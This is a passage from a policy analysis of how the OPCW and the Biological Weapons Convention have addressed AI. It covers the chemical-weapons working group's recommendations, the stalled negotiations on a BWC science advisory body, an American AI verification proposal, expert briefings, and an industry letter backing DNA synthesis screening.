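Ten of the 16 recommendations are therefore about the OPCW's own use of AI or about building capacity, three are mainly about misuse, and three are general. Counting the general recommendations and the map of threats as misuse would bring that group to seven, still fewer than the other nine. The training programme would also teach officials to recognise misuse. A simple count treats all the recommendations equally, so a list of warning signs has no more weight than a chatbot.

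The OPCW's list of warning signs would be for authorities in member states, whereas NNSA gave its list to Anthropic, which could build a classifier from it. The OPCW's suggested signs include unusual questions to chemistry software and the use of anonymous connections for sensitive questions. The company that runs the software can see these things, but a government usually cannot. For its list to have much effect on AI services, the OPCW would have to share it with the companies that run them, perhaps through the partnerships with developers that the group also recommended.

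The sections on misuse cite academic studies, RAND, SIPRI and draft guidance from the American AI Safety Institute. They cite none of the tests that developers run on their own models, although Iljazi had described this work to the group. The report does mention the Frontier Model Forum's concern that general-purpose models may make chemical weapons easier to design. But the misuse sections include no measurement of how much a frontier model helps a novice, so readers cannot use them to judge whether chatbots are more or less dangerous than specialised software.

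The group used frontier models to help write the report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped combine the members' contributions and keep successive drafts consistent, and an AI image tool produced first versions of the illustrations. This gave the members practical experience of what such models can do, but not of what a malicious user could obtain from them.

The report is restrained partly for legal reasons. The group noted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thought the organisation could contribute to standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, who was the group's vice-chair, also describe the analysis as "policy-neutral" in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides on the report. They leave political questions to the Director-General and the member states. But the OPCW could advise a company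 on its safety tests without regulating anyone. The group did recommend that the OPCW urge software vendors to adopt safeguards, and recommending that it advise companies on safety tests would hardly have been more political.

### What happened after March 2026

CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* dates the report to 3 March 2026 and lists an OPCW press release of 11 March that calls it a "landmark". The report deserves some of that praise, because it is a detailed official study of AI by a treaty organisation. The 15 experts who wrote it agreed on every recommendation, but their agreement does not commit any member state.

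The board was due to receive the summaries of the group's three meetings at its session from 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). The Director-General usually answers the board's advice in writing, as Arias did in June 2025 after its previous session. Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, succeeded him in July 2026. It is unclear which of the 16 recommendations either of them has accepted.

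The group's mandate had already expired at the end of 2025. Its first recommendation was that the OPCW keep monitoring AI through staff assessments, expert meetings or smaller groups within the board. The permanent board can return to the subject at any time, even without a new AI group. In April 2025, Arias had encouraged the board's members not to let AI crowd out other scientific developments.

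Governments continued to mention AI that autumn, mostly in general terms. At the Executive Council in October, Britain said members should update the CWC's verification system to keep up with technology, including through the next review conference in 2028. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* contains much more about Russia's use of chemical weapons.

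An American defence official, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, was more alarmed. She told a conference in London that "super intelligent systems", automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were together "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats* quotes her but gives no evidence for her claim. It is also unclear from her remark how much of the danger she attributes to AI, since a drone can deliver a chemical weapon made in the usual way.

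The annual conference of member states opened in The Hague on 23 November. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero described AI as an opportunity for peaceful chemistry and verification, but said it could also change the threat from chemical weapons. The statement again named Russia as the gravest threat to the convention. Putting Russia first is reasonable for a government that has had a nerve agent attack on its own territory.

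Members had not paid about a quarter of the 2026 budget, and Dallafior had asked all departments to pause operational activities from 1 December, as TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports. Several of the working group's recommendations, such as hiring data scientists and building a secure chatbot, needed money the OPCW did not have, but asking AI developers about their chemical tests would have cost much less.

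## The biological weapons negotiations and the missing science advisory body

The BWC has no director-general and no scientific board, so nobody there could have ordered a study of AI as the OPCW's Director-General did in 2024. Governments can raise AI at BWC meetings, as the United States did when it proposed using AI for verification, and delegates have attended briefings on it. But no group of scientists has a continuing duty to advise members on how AI affects biological weapons.

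Few member states oppose creating a science advisory body. By late August 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed on most of its design but still had not created it, largely because the same negotiations also cover sanctions, inspections and the right of a single state to block decisions.

### From the failed protocol to the 2022 decision

The BWC could have had its own organisation. In 1994 members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would have allowed international investigations. One of the group's negotiating texts has sections on investigating suspicious sites and facilities, and a draft questionnaire about the city that would host the new organisation. The talks ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and could expose American defence research and commercial secrets. An organisation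 with inspectors would have needed scientists, so members also lost a likely source of science advice.

In the following years, BWC members discussed science regularly but gave nobody the job of studying it between meetings. Science was a standing agenda item from 2012 to 2015 (BWC Meeting of the States Parties, 2013), and the next programme, for 2018 to 2020, set aside two days a year for it (BWC Meeting of Experts, 2019). The International Science Council (2025) says this left members relying on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from governments. It argues that a dedicated mechanism would keep every member informed, whatever its own scientific resources. This is especially relevant to frontier AI because Britain can ask its own institute to test a model, but most BWC members have nothing similar.

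In 2016, Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee for the BWC, and the United States submitted a paper on how to review science effectively (InterAcademy Partnership, 2016). Both governments have since held up parts of the negotiations, but probably not because they object to science advice itself.

At the review conference in late 2022, members considered detailed plans for an advisory body. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that they cut more and more of the detail in the final week to reach consensus. The one short paragraph that remained recorded their decision to develop a mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, which committed them to designing the body but not to creating it.

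The conference gave the design work to a Working Group open to all members. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the group's mandate, which allowed 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, with the work to be finished by the end of 2025 if possible. Science was only one of the group's seven topics, which also included verification and international cooperation. The group must adopt its report by consensus and can only make recommendations to the next review conference, in 2027.

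### How the advisory body would work

Some members originally wanted a small panel of experts, while others wanted a body that any member could join. CBW Events (2024) reported that most of the delegations that expressed a preference in August 2024 were content with a combination of the two.

If members wanted to know whether AI could help someone redesign a virus, a review conference could assign the question to a Review Group open to every member state. A smaller Reporting Committee of experts would examine the evidence and write a report. If the question needed specialists, a temporary working group could bring together virologists and AI researchers. The findings would then go through the Review Group to the member governments.

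The table shows how much of this the delegates had provisionally agreed when the Working Group's ninth session ended on 21 August 2026. It draws on CBW Events' daily reports and on United Nations transcripts, which are made with speech-recognition software and are not official records.

| Part of the design | Provisionally agreed | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | Open to all members; meets in Geneva for four days a year | The role of consensus in its work |
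| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts who act in a personal capacity; a procedure for filling vacancies | Wording on geographical and gender balance |
| Temporary working groups | Set up for a specific time; 60 days' notice, which the group's members can shorten | How far the annual meeting of member states can oversee the work |
| Reports | One a year to member states, and a five-year compilation for the review conference | Whether the annual meeting has a formal role in considering them |
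| Renewal | Each review conference reviews the body and decides whether to renew it | Whether the text should say "by consensus" |

The 25 experts are supposed to be independent, but governments would nominate them. In February 2026 delegates increasingly favoured a procedure in which the mechanism's chair would compile a list from the nominations and the review conference would adopt it as a whole. Members had agreed to pay for the experts from their compulsory contributions to the BWC. The United Nations (2026) transcript shows that Canada accepted this on condition that the experts really were independent, because members do not normally pay for one another's government representatives to attend meetings. On 18 August delegates had no answer to what should happen if an expert hid a conflict of interest, or whether to blame the government that had nominated the person.

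The dispute over balance is partly about whether affected countries are represented. Uganda said it had many disease outbreaks and would be shocked if people discussed matters affecting it without representatives from countries like it. Panama argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe were vulnerable in different ways. On 18 August the United States was the only delegation that refused to join a consensus on including wording about balance, and its delegate did not say why. Three days later Pakistan presented softer language from a small-group discussion. Spain, whose delegates had been in other meetings during that discussion, objected that the new language weakened the reference to gender balance.

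Delegates made more progress on how often the scientists should report. Russia and Cuba thought an annual report to the review conference was enough and saw no need for another to the annual meeting of member states. Iran wanted all the committee's work to reach the conference through the Review Group. Britain replied that a body meant to advise on emerging science would lose much of its value if it held five annual reports for one conference. On 19 August delegates settled on annual reports to "states parties", wording that avoided naming the annual meeting. This may be the most useful thing they agreed all week for a subject like AI, because a five-year cycle that started in 2022 would have delivered its first advice on ChatGPT in 2027.

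### A rehearsal in Trieste

Scientists have already tested the proposed body, choosing AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the exercise, which the partnership ran with the American national academies. It began in November 2023 with an open online meeting to narrow down the questions. A smaller group of 38 participants from 32 countries then met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024, with 20 observers online. The participants heard three briefings, split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm security and cooperation, and reviewed a draft report together.

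The participants considered language models and biological design tools highly relevant to the BWC. They were most concerned about protein-design software, because somebody might use it to create toxins. They also noted that AI produces information rather than organisms, so making a weapon would still require a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported an attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some participants worried that attention to AI would distract governments from older biological threats, which might be easier to carry out.

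The report suggests in one passage that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and in another that it could widen it. It explains that the more hopeful discussion had considered only access to the tools, not the money and expertise needed to use them. The participants proposed next steps such as a primer on AI for BWC members and a temporary working group that would include virologists and AI specialists.

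An Iranian scientist was one of the two rapporteurs and an American scientist was the science adviser, although their governments have been on opposite sides of the Working Group's dispute over sanctions. But the exercise avoided the hardest problems, because the organisers chose the participants, nobody had to negotiate the subject with 189 governments, and the report made no recommendations. It therefore shows that scientists from many countries can produce a useful summary in two days, but it does not show that governments would let them publish one that those governments disliked.

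Part of the technical assessment also aged quickly. The participants in Trieste noted that protein-design tools did not work for more complex systems such as viruses, though they warned that some of AI's limits might fade. On 17 August 2026 the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, pointed to recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. He told delegates that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges", as well as opportunities for medicine. Meyer is a diplomat, and his remark does not establish how dangerous such viruses are or how much the AI contributed. A standing committee could have examined those questions, but the Trieste group had finished its work two and a half years earlier.

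### How sanctions can hold up advice on AI

The science body is paired with a proposed mechanism for international cooperation and assistance. Article X of the BWC gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. Some importing countries complain that exporters deny them this right by refusing export licences. Non-aligned countries had already pressed for a cooperation committee during the protocol talks of the 1990s, and the promise of a cooperation mechanism was essential to the 2022 consensus.

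Some delegates therefore insist that the science and cooperation mechanisms have equal prominence. In August they reordered paragraphs so that the two texts would match. In February one delegation had refused to settle the number of staff for the science body until it knew the number for the cooperation body.

By December 2024 delegates considered the science proposal the more mature of the two, according to CBW Events (2024). Many of them wanted a special conference in 2025 to adopt both mechanisms early. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the December session by announcing an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share. Thirty-nine governments, including the United States, put their names to a paper giving their own interpretation, but a special conference would also have needed consensus. If the plan had worked, the BWC might have had its science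 body while the OPCW's working group was still studying AI.

Sanctions are probably the hardest subject in the negotiations. Some governments argue that economic sanctions, which the draft calls "unilateral coercive measures", are incompatible with Article X. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help somebody build a biological weapon. At the closing meeting on 21 August, India reported a delicate compromise between the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. The draft said that an advisory group on cooperation "should" produce a factual report. According to the United Nations transcript, when delegates discussed this in the full meeting, the United States preferred "may", Iran wanted "will", and they left the question open.

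Funding caused a similar problem. The United States objected to letting the cooperation fund accept contributions from donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union, but did not make its concerns clear. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. These disputes are unrelated to what scientists should tell governments about AI, but the Working Group is negotiating a single report, and delegations treat it as a package.

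The protocol failed over verification, which has also slowed the science text. Members agree that the 2027 conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, but not on whether any new measures must be legally binding or which parts of the treaty those measures should cover. In February the United States wanted to focus on the ban on developing and possessing biological weapons and the duty to destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Many other members wanted broader coverage, and some wanted it to include cooperation under Article X.

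On 18 August Russia withheld approval from several science paragraphs, including one on how to appoint the body's chair and vice-chairs, until other delegations accepted paragraph 16 in a different part of the draft. In the February draft that paragraph dealt with verification, and the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" the day before. Russia therefore seems to have been holding up an uncontroversial provision on the body's leadership to get agreement on verification. Russia said other governments were holding back text they had already accepted in informal talks, and that it would do the same until they stopped. This has some logic, but Meyer told the Russian delegate that he thought Russia was the only one doing it.

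The argument over consensus matters most for the science body. Supporters of the rule say multilateral diplomacy depends on it, while critics say it gives every state a veto. Scientists can agree broadly and still record dissent. If the Reporting Committee had to follow the diplomats' rule, one expert could keep an awkward finding about AI out of its report.

In February some delegations called for consensus reports from the scientists, though many of them would have accepted reports that set out differing views. UNIDIR reports that at its August event on the mechanism's design, speakers with experience of other advisory bodies thought that openly recording dissent was legitimate and often more useful. Few negotiators have that experience. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) estimates that perhaps only a handful of those in the room in February had gone through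 the earlier efforts to teach diplomats how science advice works.

The rule could also affect whether the body survives. Delegates have provisionally agreed that each review conference will decide whether to renew it. If that decision needs consensus, a government that dislikes the advice could make the body lapse after five years by objecting. Letting the body continue until members agree to end it, an option some delegates raised in February, would protect the scientists much better.

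CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the general direction of the talks. A week before the August session, their ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. The vast majority of delegations broadly supported the package. But the United States was alone in its position on balance among the experts, and nearly alone in its position on outside donors, so it would be unfair to blame Iran and Russia for every delay.

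### The text and the days that remain

The chair's staff highlight text in green when delegates approve it in a formal meeting and in yellow when they have accepted it only in informal talks. The amount of agreed text has grown quickly:

| Date | Share of the draft report |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half in green |
| 13 February 2026 | About 75% in green or yellow |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% in green |
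| 21 August 2026 | 93.5% in green or yellow |

The first figure comes from CBW Events (2025). All the figures cover the whole draft, not just the science mechanism. None of the approvals is final, so a government that accepted a paragraph in August is not bound by it if the complete report fails.

Measuring progress by the amount of text also understates the remaining gap. A phrase as short as "by consensus" could determine whether the scientists can publish a disagreement and whether their body continues after its first review. Meyer himself compared the negotiations to climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem.

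The Working Group had used 50 of its 60 days by the end of its February session and used five more in August. The last five are set aside for its tenth session, which UNODA (2026) lists for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva. As of 4 December, it was unknown whether the group would adopt its report. The annual meeting of member states follows from 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

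Even an agreement in December would not produce advice on AI straight away. Meyer has urged delegates to find a way for the 2027 conference to put the decisions into effect immediately, because some might otherwise have to wait until the next conference in 2032. Member states would need a one-off arrangement for the first appointments, because the chair of the science body is supposed to compile the list of experts before the conference meets, but the body will not have a chair until the conference creates it. Even then, the first annual report would be unlikely to arrive before 2028.

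Failure would probably mean a much longer delay. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates on his last working day in Geneva that "the whole process risks imploding". He did not expect members to repeat four years of work. CBW Events doubts that many governments would pay for another long negotiation, and reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder about using the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead.

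That older treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could demand a cooperation mechanism in exchange for a scientific one. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so scientists working under it would have a natural role in investigating a suspected attack but much less basis for studying whether AI is helping somebody prepare one.

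## AI proposals and briefings brought to the Biological Weapons Convention

BWC members have no scientific body to consult about AI, so they have mostly heard about it from individual governments and outside organisations. The most prominent proposal came from President Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Science academies, think tanks and a UN research institute have brought most of the other ideas, usually at lunchtime events or online briefings outside the formal negotiations.

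### The American proposal for AI verification

Trump's announcement surprised many people because the United States had rejected the draft protocol in 2001 and had since been reluctant to discuss verification. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a detailed and very critical account by a longtime observer of BWC meetings, points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. It concludes from his delivery that the sentence about AI was in his prepared text and so probably had the administration's approval. But the administration published nothing explaining what the system would check or who would run it.

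In Russia's first reaction, on 25 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the initiative "brilliant" but said it must be documented, TASS reported. It is unclear how much of the initiative he was praising. TASS described it as a proposal to stop the development of biological weapons, while Fakti's *Russia ready to join global biological weapons ban* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, connects his comment to the plan for AI verification. The plan had no written terms, so his request for a document was reasonable and his praise did not commit Russia to anything.

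No such document reached the BWC in 2025. American diplomats briefed several governments on the idea a few days before the Working Group met in December, but did not submit a working paper. On 15 December they held a lunchtime side event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists three questions for discussion, starting with "What exactly is AI?"

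DiNanno was more specific than Trump. He said AI could help governments compile their annual declarations under the BWC, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect a biological incident early and work out who was responsible. It could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He said these uses might "possibly support eventual verification measures". In his last paragraph he called for new thinking about verification, but did not connect it to AI.

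Officials from three other departments then discussed uses such as monitoring pandemics and developing vaccines. According to The Trench, an NGO representative asked how anyone would ensure that AI worked for verification and that states kept trusting it, but the speakers avoided the questions.

In less than three months, the "AI verification system" had become a list of ways AI might help governments carry out the treaty. Several of them are worthwhile, but a government can use software to fill in its own forms without letting anyone else check them. There was little sign of the proposal in the formal talks. When the August 2026 session opened, CBW Events noted only one working paper, from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

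### What AI could and could not check

The BWC has no inspectors, but software could analyse the voluntary annual declarations that members exchange, known as confidence-building measures, and a great deal of public material, such as scientific papers, patents and procurement notices. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* suggests several uses for AI, which the table lists alongside the questions that would remain open.

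| Material | What AI could do | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Annual declarations | Compare years and countries, and find gaps | Whether a state left something out on purpose |
| Public sources | Flag a sudden change in a laboratory's purchases or publications | Why the change happened |
| Satellite images | Help a team plan a visit | Whether the state would let the team in |
| Samples from an outbreak | Help distinguish an engineered pathogen from a natural one | Who released it, and why |

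The declarations would give the system limited data. Georgetown Security Studies Review, citing the ISU's 2025 annual report, says 113 states had submitted declarations and 74 of them had restricted access. That leaves public declarations from 39 states, about a fifth of the BWC's 189 members. Governments could let the system read the restricted declarations, but 76 members had submitted nothing. The system would therefore have the most data on the states that publish most, and might flag them more often for that reason. A state with a secret programme could also plant false information for the system to find.

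A calculation with invented numbers shows how to treat the system's warnings. Suppose that four of the 189 members have secret weapons programmes. The software flags three of them, but it also wrongly flags one in ten of the other 185 members, or 18.5 on average. The chance that a flagged state has a programme is then

3 ÷ (3 + 18.5) ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. That is good enough for deciding which governments to ask for an explanation, because a question costs little. As grounds for an accusation it would be terrible. Georgetown Security Studies Review accordingly wants human analysts to review each flag and the government concerned to get a chance to reply in writing. If doubts remained, members could use the consultations that Article V of the BWC already allows.

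Better software would not solve the problem of intent. The BWC covers any biological material or equipment relevant to weapons unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities. As CBW Events explains, this rule keeps the ban up to date as science develops. But it also means that two laboratories could have the same equipment and bacteria, and one could be violating the treaty solely because of what the people in charge plan to do with them.

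Researchers at two universities in Hamburg are developing a model that learns the normal profile of a bacterial strain in an industrial process and flags when someone may have replaced it with a harmful one. UNIDIR describes the project as early-stage research. It is one of the more convincing ideas for AI in verification, because it would check what a factory is making while protecting commercial secrets. However, somebody would have to take measurements inside the factory, and the BWC gives outsiders no right to do so.

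Filippa Lentzos, a biological weapons specialist at King's College London, said in a statement for the General Assembly's disarmament committee that verification should be based on declarations, consultations and, if necessary, visits, which AI could "augment, but not replace" (*Statement on Biological Weapons*, 2025). She wanted states to decide what verification should achieve before they chose the tools, whereas the American proposal chose the tools first. SIPRI (2026) also examined how AI could support the ban on biological weapons, including questions of human oversight, data quality and the tension between transparency and security.

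A small trial would still be worthwhile. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year pilot that would use only declarations and public sources. Its organisers could measure whether declarations became more complete, how many questions between governments it prompted and whether states found it fair. Members wouldn't have to settle the argument over a binding verification system first, but they would have to agree on who ran the software. Russia or China might reject an American company's model, and the United States would be at least as likely to reject a Russian or Chinese one.

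### Whether the offer was worth taking up

Fluegel, whose article appeared eleven days before the side event, accepted most of the technical objections but saw a political opportunity. Trump, who distrusted international institutions, had publicly promised to strengthen one, and Russia had welcomed the idea. Fluegel wanted delegates to use the remark to start a conversation before the administration lost interest. He suggested offering Trump something he would like, such as the chance to export American AI to poorer countries for medical research and for preparing declarations, which could also meet some of the demands for cooperation under Article X. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, also welcomed the announcement as "a promising step" (NTI 2025).

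The Trench describes the whole initiative as empty. Its author, who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, recalls three earlier occasions when an American secretary or under secretary of state addressed delegates. DiNanno spoke at lunch, while the earlier three spoke in the official meeting, from the American seat or the podium.

The record since then supports The Trench on substance, since a government serious about a verification system would presumably have put it in writing within a year. It does not entirely refute Fluegel, whose plan also required other governments to pursue the Americans. The Trench says that, apart from a few commentaries, the world stayed silent after the speech. A delegation could have tested whether Washington was serious by proposing a pilot and asking the United States to pay for it.

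### Side events and briefings

Outside organisations had been discussing AI in connection with the BWC for almost two years before Trump's speech. The InterAcademy Partnership, which later ran a trial of the proposed science body in Trieste, held an invitation-only online meeting about AI on 14 November 2023, under a rule against attributing remarks to anyone. The Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports that the scientists in Trieste thought the future body could work with the AI industry as well as with other scientists. They also wanted organisations to build shared environments for testing AI tools on biological data and checking the accuracy of their predictions.

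NTI has held more than one event in Geneva about AI. At one, titled *The Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, it presented the recommendations of its report on AI that can help engineer living things. On 13 August 2025, during a Working Group session, it held another on what governments, companies and civil society could do about the risks. There it promoted its AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together scientists, policymakers and people from industry. "AIxBio" refers to the overlap between AI and biology.

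A working group from a separate three-way dialogue, organised by INHR and CNAS, also consulted specialists at the BWC in 2025 and at a large AI conference in Shanghai. According to INHR/CNAS (2025), members took part as individuals and prepared proposals for governments.

The most regular channel is a series of online briefings that UNIDIR runs with the ISU. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* aims to bring scientists and diplomats together and support the Working Group's discussions of science. Clarissa Rios Rojas of the ISU moderated both AI sessions described below. The briefings therefore have the support of BWC staff, but they produce no agreed advice, and members do not have to respond.

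On 26 November 2025, less than two weeks before the Working Group met, a session covered AI tools for designing molecules and organisms. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists speakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND Europe, SynBio Africa and University College Cork. Three of them wrote recommendations, which appear in UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations*.

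Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tied her proposals to particular paragraphs of the Working Group's draft. She wanted the new science body to start with AI and the life sciences, because developers update their models within weeks while the BWC's cycles take years. She also proposed an exercise in which governments would use AI to search trade data and public sources for signs of a simulated violation. The exercise would have tested part of Trump's idea without an inspection. She wanted access to cloud computing and AI models to count as assistance under Article X, which would help countries that cannot afford the hardware. She also wanted codes of conduct for biologists to cover AI engineers.

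Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa proposed a common safety framework for biological design tools, with filters, audits and access levels based on risk. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe wanted the science body to share its findings on AI promptly, so that countries could ask for help with weaknesses in their national laws.

The next session on AI, on 5 February 2026, four days before the Working Group met, dealt directly with frontier models. UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) names four speakers: Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models in the European Union; Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute; Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation; and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. Over an hour and a half, they discussed how governments could regulate AI according to its risks and spot new dangers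 early without obstructing peaceful biology. UNIDIR does not appear to have published recommendations from the session.

### What reached the negotiating text

There is no clear evidence that any panellist's proposal entered the draft that BWC members are negotiating. Nelson's idea for AI engineers would have built on a passage about the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code written mainly for people who work in biology laboratories. In August 2026, the United States proposed deleting the sentence mentioning the guidelines. Iran wanted to "take note" of them rather than "acknowledge" them, and China, which had earlier preferred "endorse", said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Delegates were still arguing over whether to mention the existing code, so a proposal to extend it to AI engineers had poor prospects.

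Her proposal for the science body's first subject may have been more successful. By the end of that session, delegates had provisionally agreed on the paragraph about topics for the body's Review Group, according to CBW Events (2026), which does not list the topics. Successive drafts would have to be compared to find out whether AI is among them and whether the idea came from the briefing. An expert could also have changed a delegate's mind without affecting the text.

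The record of AI companies' participation in BWC meetings is just as incomplete. Neither the November nor the February briefing had a speaker from a frontier developer. NTI's announcement of its August 2025 event mentions industry but names no panellists. The UN's listing for *AIxBio Tools and Biological Weapons* (2025), a session at the UN building in Geneva on 10 December, gives neither speakers nor materials. So there is no clear public record of a frontier developer taking part in a BWC meeting, though company staff could have joined an online briefing, attended a side event or advised a national delegation privately.

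The companies were willing to discuss the subject elsewhere. In June 2026 an American commission on biodefence held an event in Washington, and the programme in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* listed a panel of "leading AI developers and model evaluators". The panellists were to explain what their safety tests had found and where AI might help someone turn a malicious plan into a weapon, which would also have been useful to BWC delegates.

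### The letter to Congress

On 4 June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking American legislators to make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. The letter does not mention the Biological Weapons Convention. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, provides the text and the full list of signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

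Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. If something looks wrong, they can refuse the order or ask questions before shipping it. The signatories also wanted companies to keep records. A malicious customer might split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and order them separately, and investigators could later use the records to reconstruct the sequence. Manufacturers of machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory would also have to introduce checks.

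Screening orders for synthetic genetic material is one of the better ways to stop somebody who has used AI to plan a biological weapon, because the plan is useless without the material. It also works regardless of which model the person used. The signatories described the evidence on AI's present danger as "genuinely mixed" and said that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. That helped them attract Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of AI hype, as well as people who are very worried about AI. Most screening relies on lists of known threats, so it may miss a harmful AI-designed sequence that resembles nothing on them. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests using AI to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

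The AI companies were also asking Congress to regulate a different industry, since most of the cost would fall on firms that make DNA rather than firms that make models. But executives from several DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed too, and they had a commercial reason to. Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. The Center for Health Security (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, explains that some competitors save money by not screening, which puts the companies that do at a disadvantage. A law that applied to every supplier would remove that disadvantage.

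An existing American framework already relied on the government's power as a customer. Recipients of federal money were supposed to follow it from April 2025. The center estimates that the federal government funds 75 per cent of life sciences research, which would leave about a quarter outside the framework, including, presumably, anyone paying privately for a weapon. Congress could close this gap by writing rules for every supplier in the country and punishing those that break them. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist by another signatory, argues that a rule without audits or penalties is only voluntary guidance.

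The BWC could not have offered this, because its meetings have no authority over DNA companies and its members would need consensus for any new standard. Ryan Teo suggested wording in UNIDIR's *Panelists Recommendations* (2026) under which states would be "encouraged" to develop national approaches to screening and to promote voluntary standards among suppliers. Even if every delegation had accepted it, a company could have ignored it to save money. Congress needs majorities rather than consensus, and it does not first have to settle a dispute with Iran over sanctions, as BWC members do.

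The American government has since introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to an article in *Science* listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Such rules are consistent with DiNanno's earlier speech in Geneva, where he named better screening as a way to strengthen the BWC.

Many of the suppliers that do not screen are outside the United States, according to the Center for Health Security, and an American law would not stop customers in other countries from ordering from them. Some international cooperation is possible without a treaty. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS has developed open-source screening software that covers more than fifty sets of national and international rules, and presented it at UNIDIR's August 2026 event. But suppliers will use it only if they choose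 to or their governments require it.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". That may be right about limits on AI models, which would be very hard to verify. A shared standard for screening DNA orders is much easier to ask for, because companies already know how to screen and an auditor can check them by sending a test order. BWC members could recommend such a standard in 2027 without giving anyone the right to inspect a laboratory, and each government would then have to enforce it at home.

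## How institutions and expertise explain the differences

The people who know most about frontier AI and these weapons seldom have the power to agree on rules about them. The table shows how the six cases rate on the four yardsticks, with the main reason for each rating. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them up or down a step.

| Case | Expert study | Standing advisory process | Agreed official text | Contact with developers or models |
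|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strategists | Strong: detailed studies since 2017, mostly on AI in general | None: projects ended with their grants | None: strategists cannot adopt any | Weak: AI researchers attended RAND's 2017 workshops |
| Diplomacy on nuclear command | Weak: the NPT has no body to commission studies | None: the NPT has no science panel | Some: a General Assembly resolution, but nothing from the NPT | None in the public record |
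| Nuclear experts working on frontier models | Some: a few simulations with named models | Weak: exchanges depend on the goodwill of companies and agencies | None: the participants cannot speak for treaty members | Strong: NNSA tested Claude for a year |
| OPCW | Strong: 15 experts worked for a year, though little on frontier models | Strong: a permanent board advises the Director-General | Weak: the experts agreed, but this commits no state | Some: a Google DeepMind scientist joined the group |
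| BWC negotiations | Weak: science academies ran one trial exercise | Weak: members have designed a body but not created it | Weak: provisional wording on the body itself | None in the public record |
| Proposals and briefings to the BWC | Some: talks and short papers by specialists | Weak: a regular briefing series with no duty to advise | None: no proposal has clearly reached the draft | Weak: related forums include industry, but published panels list no frontier developer |

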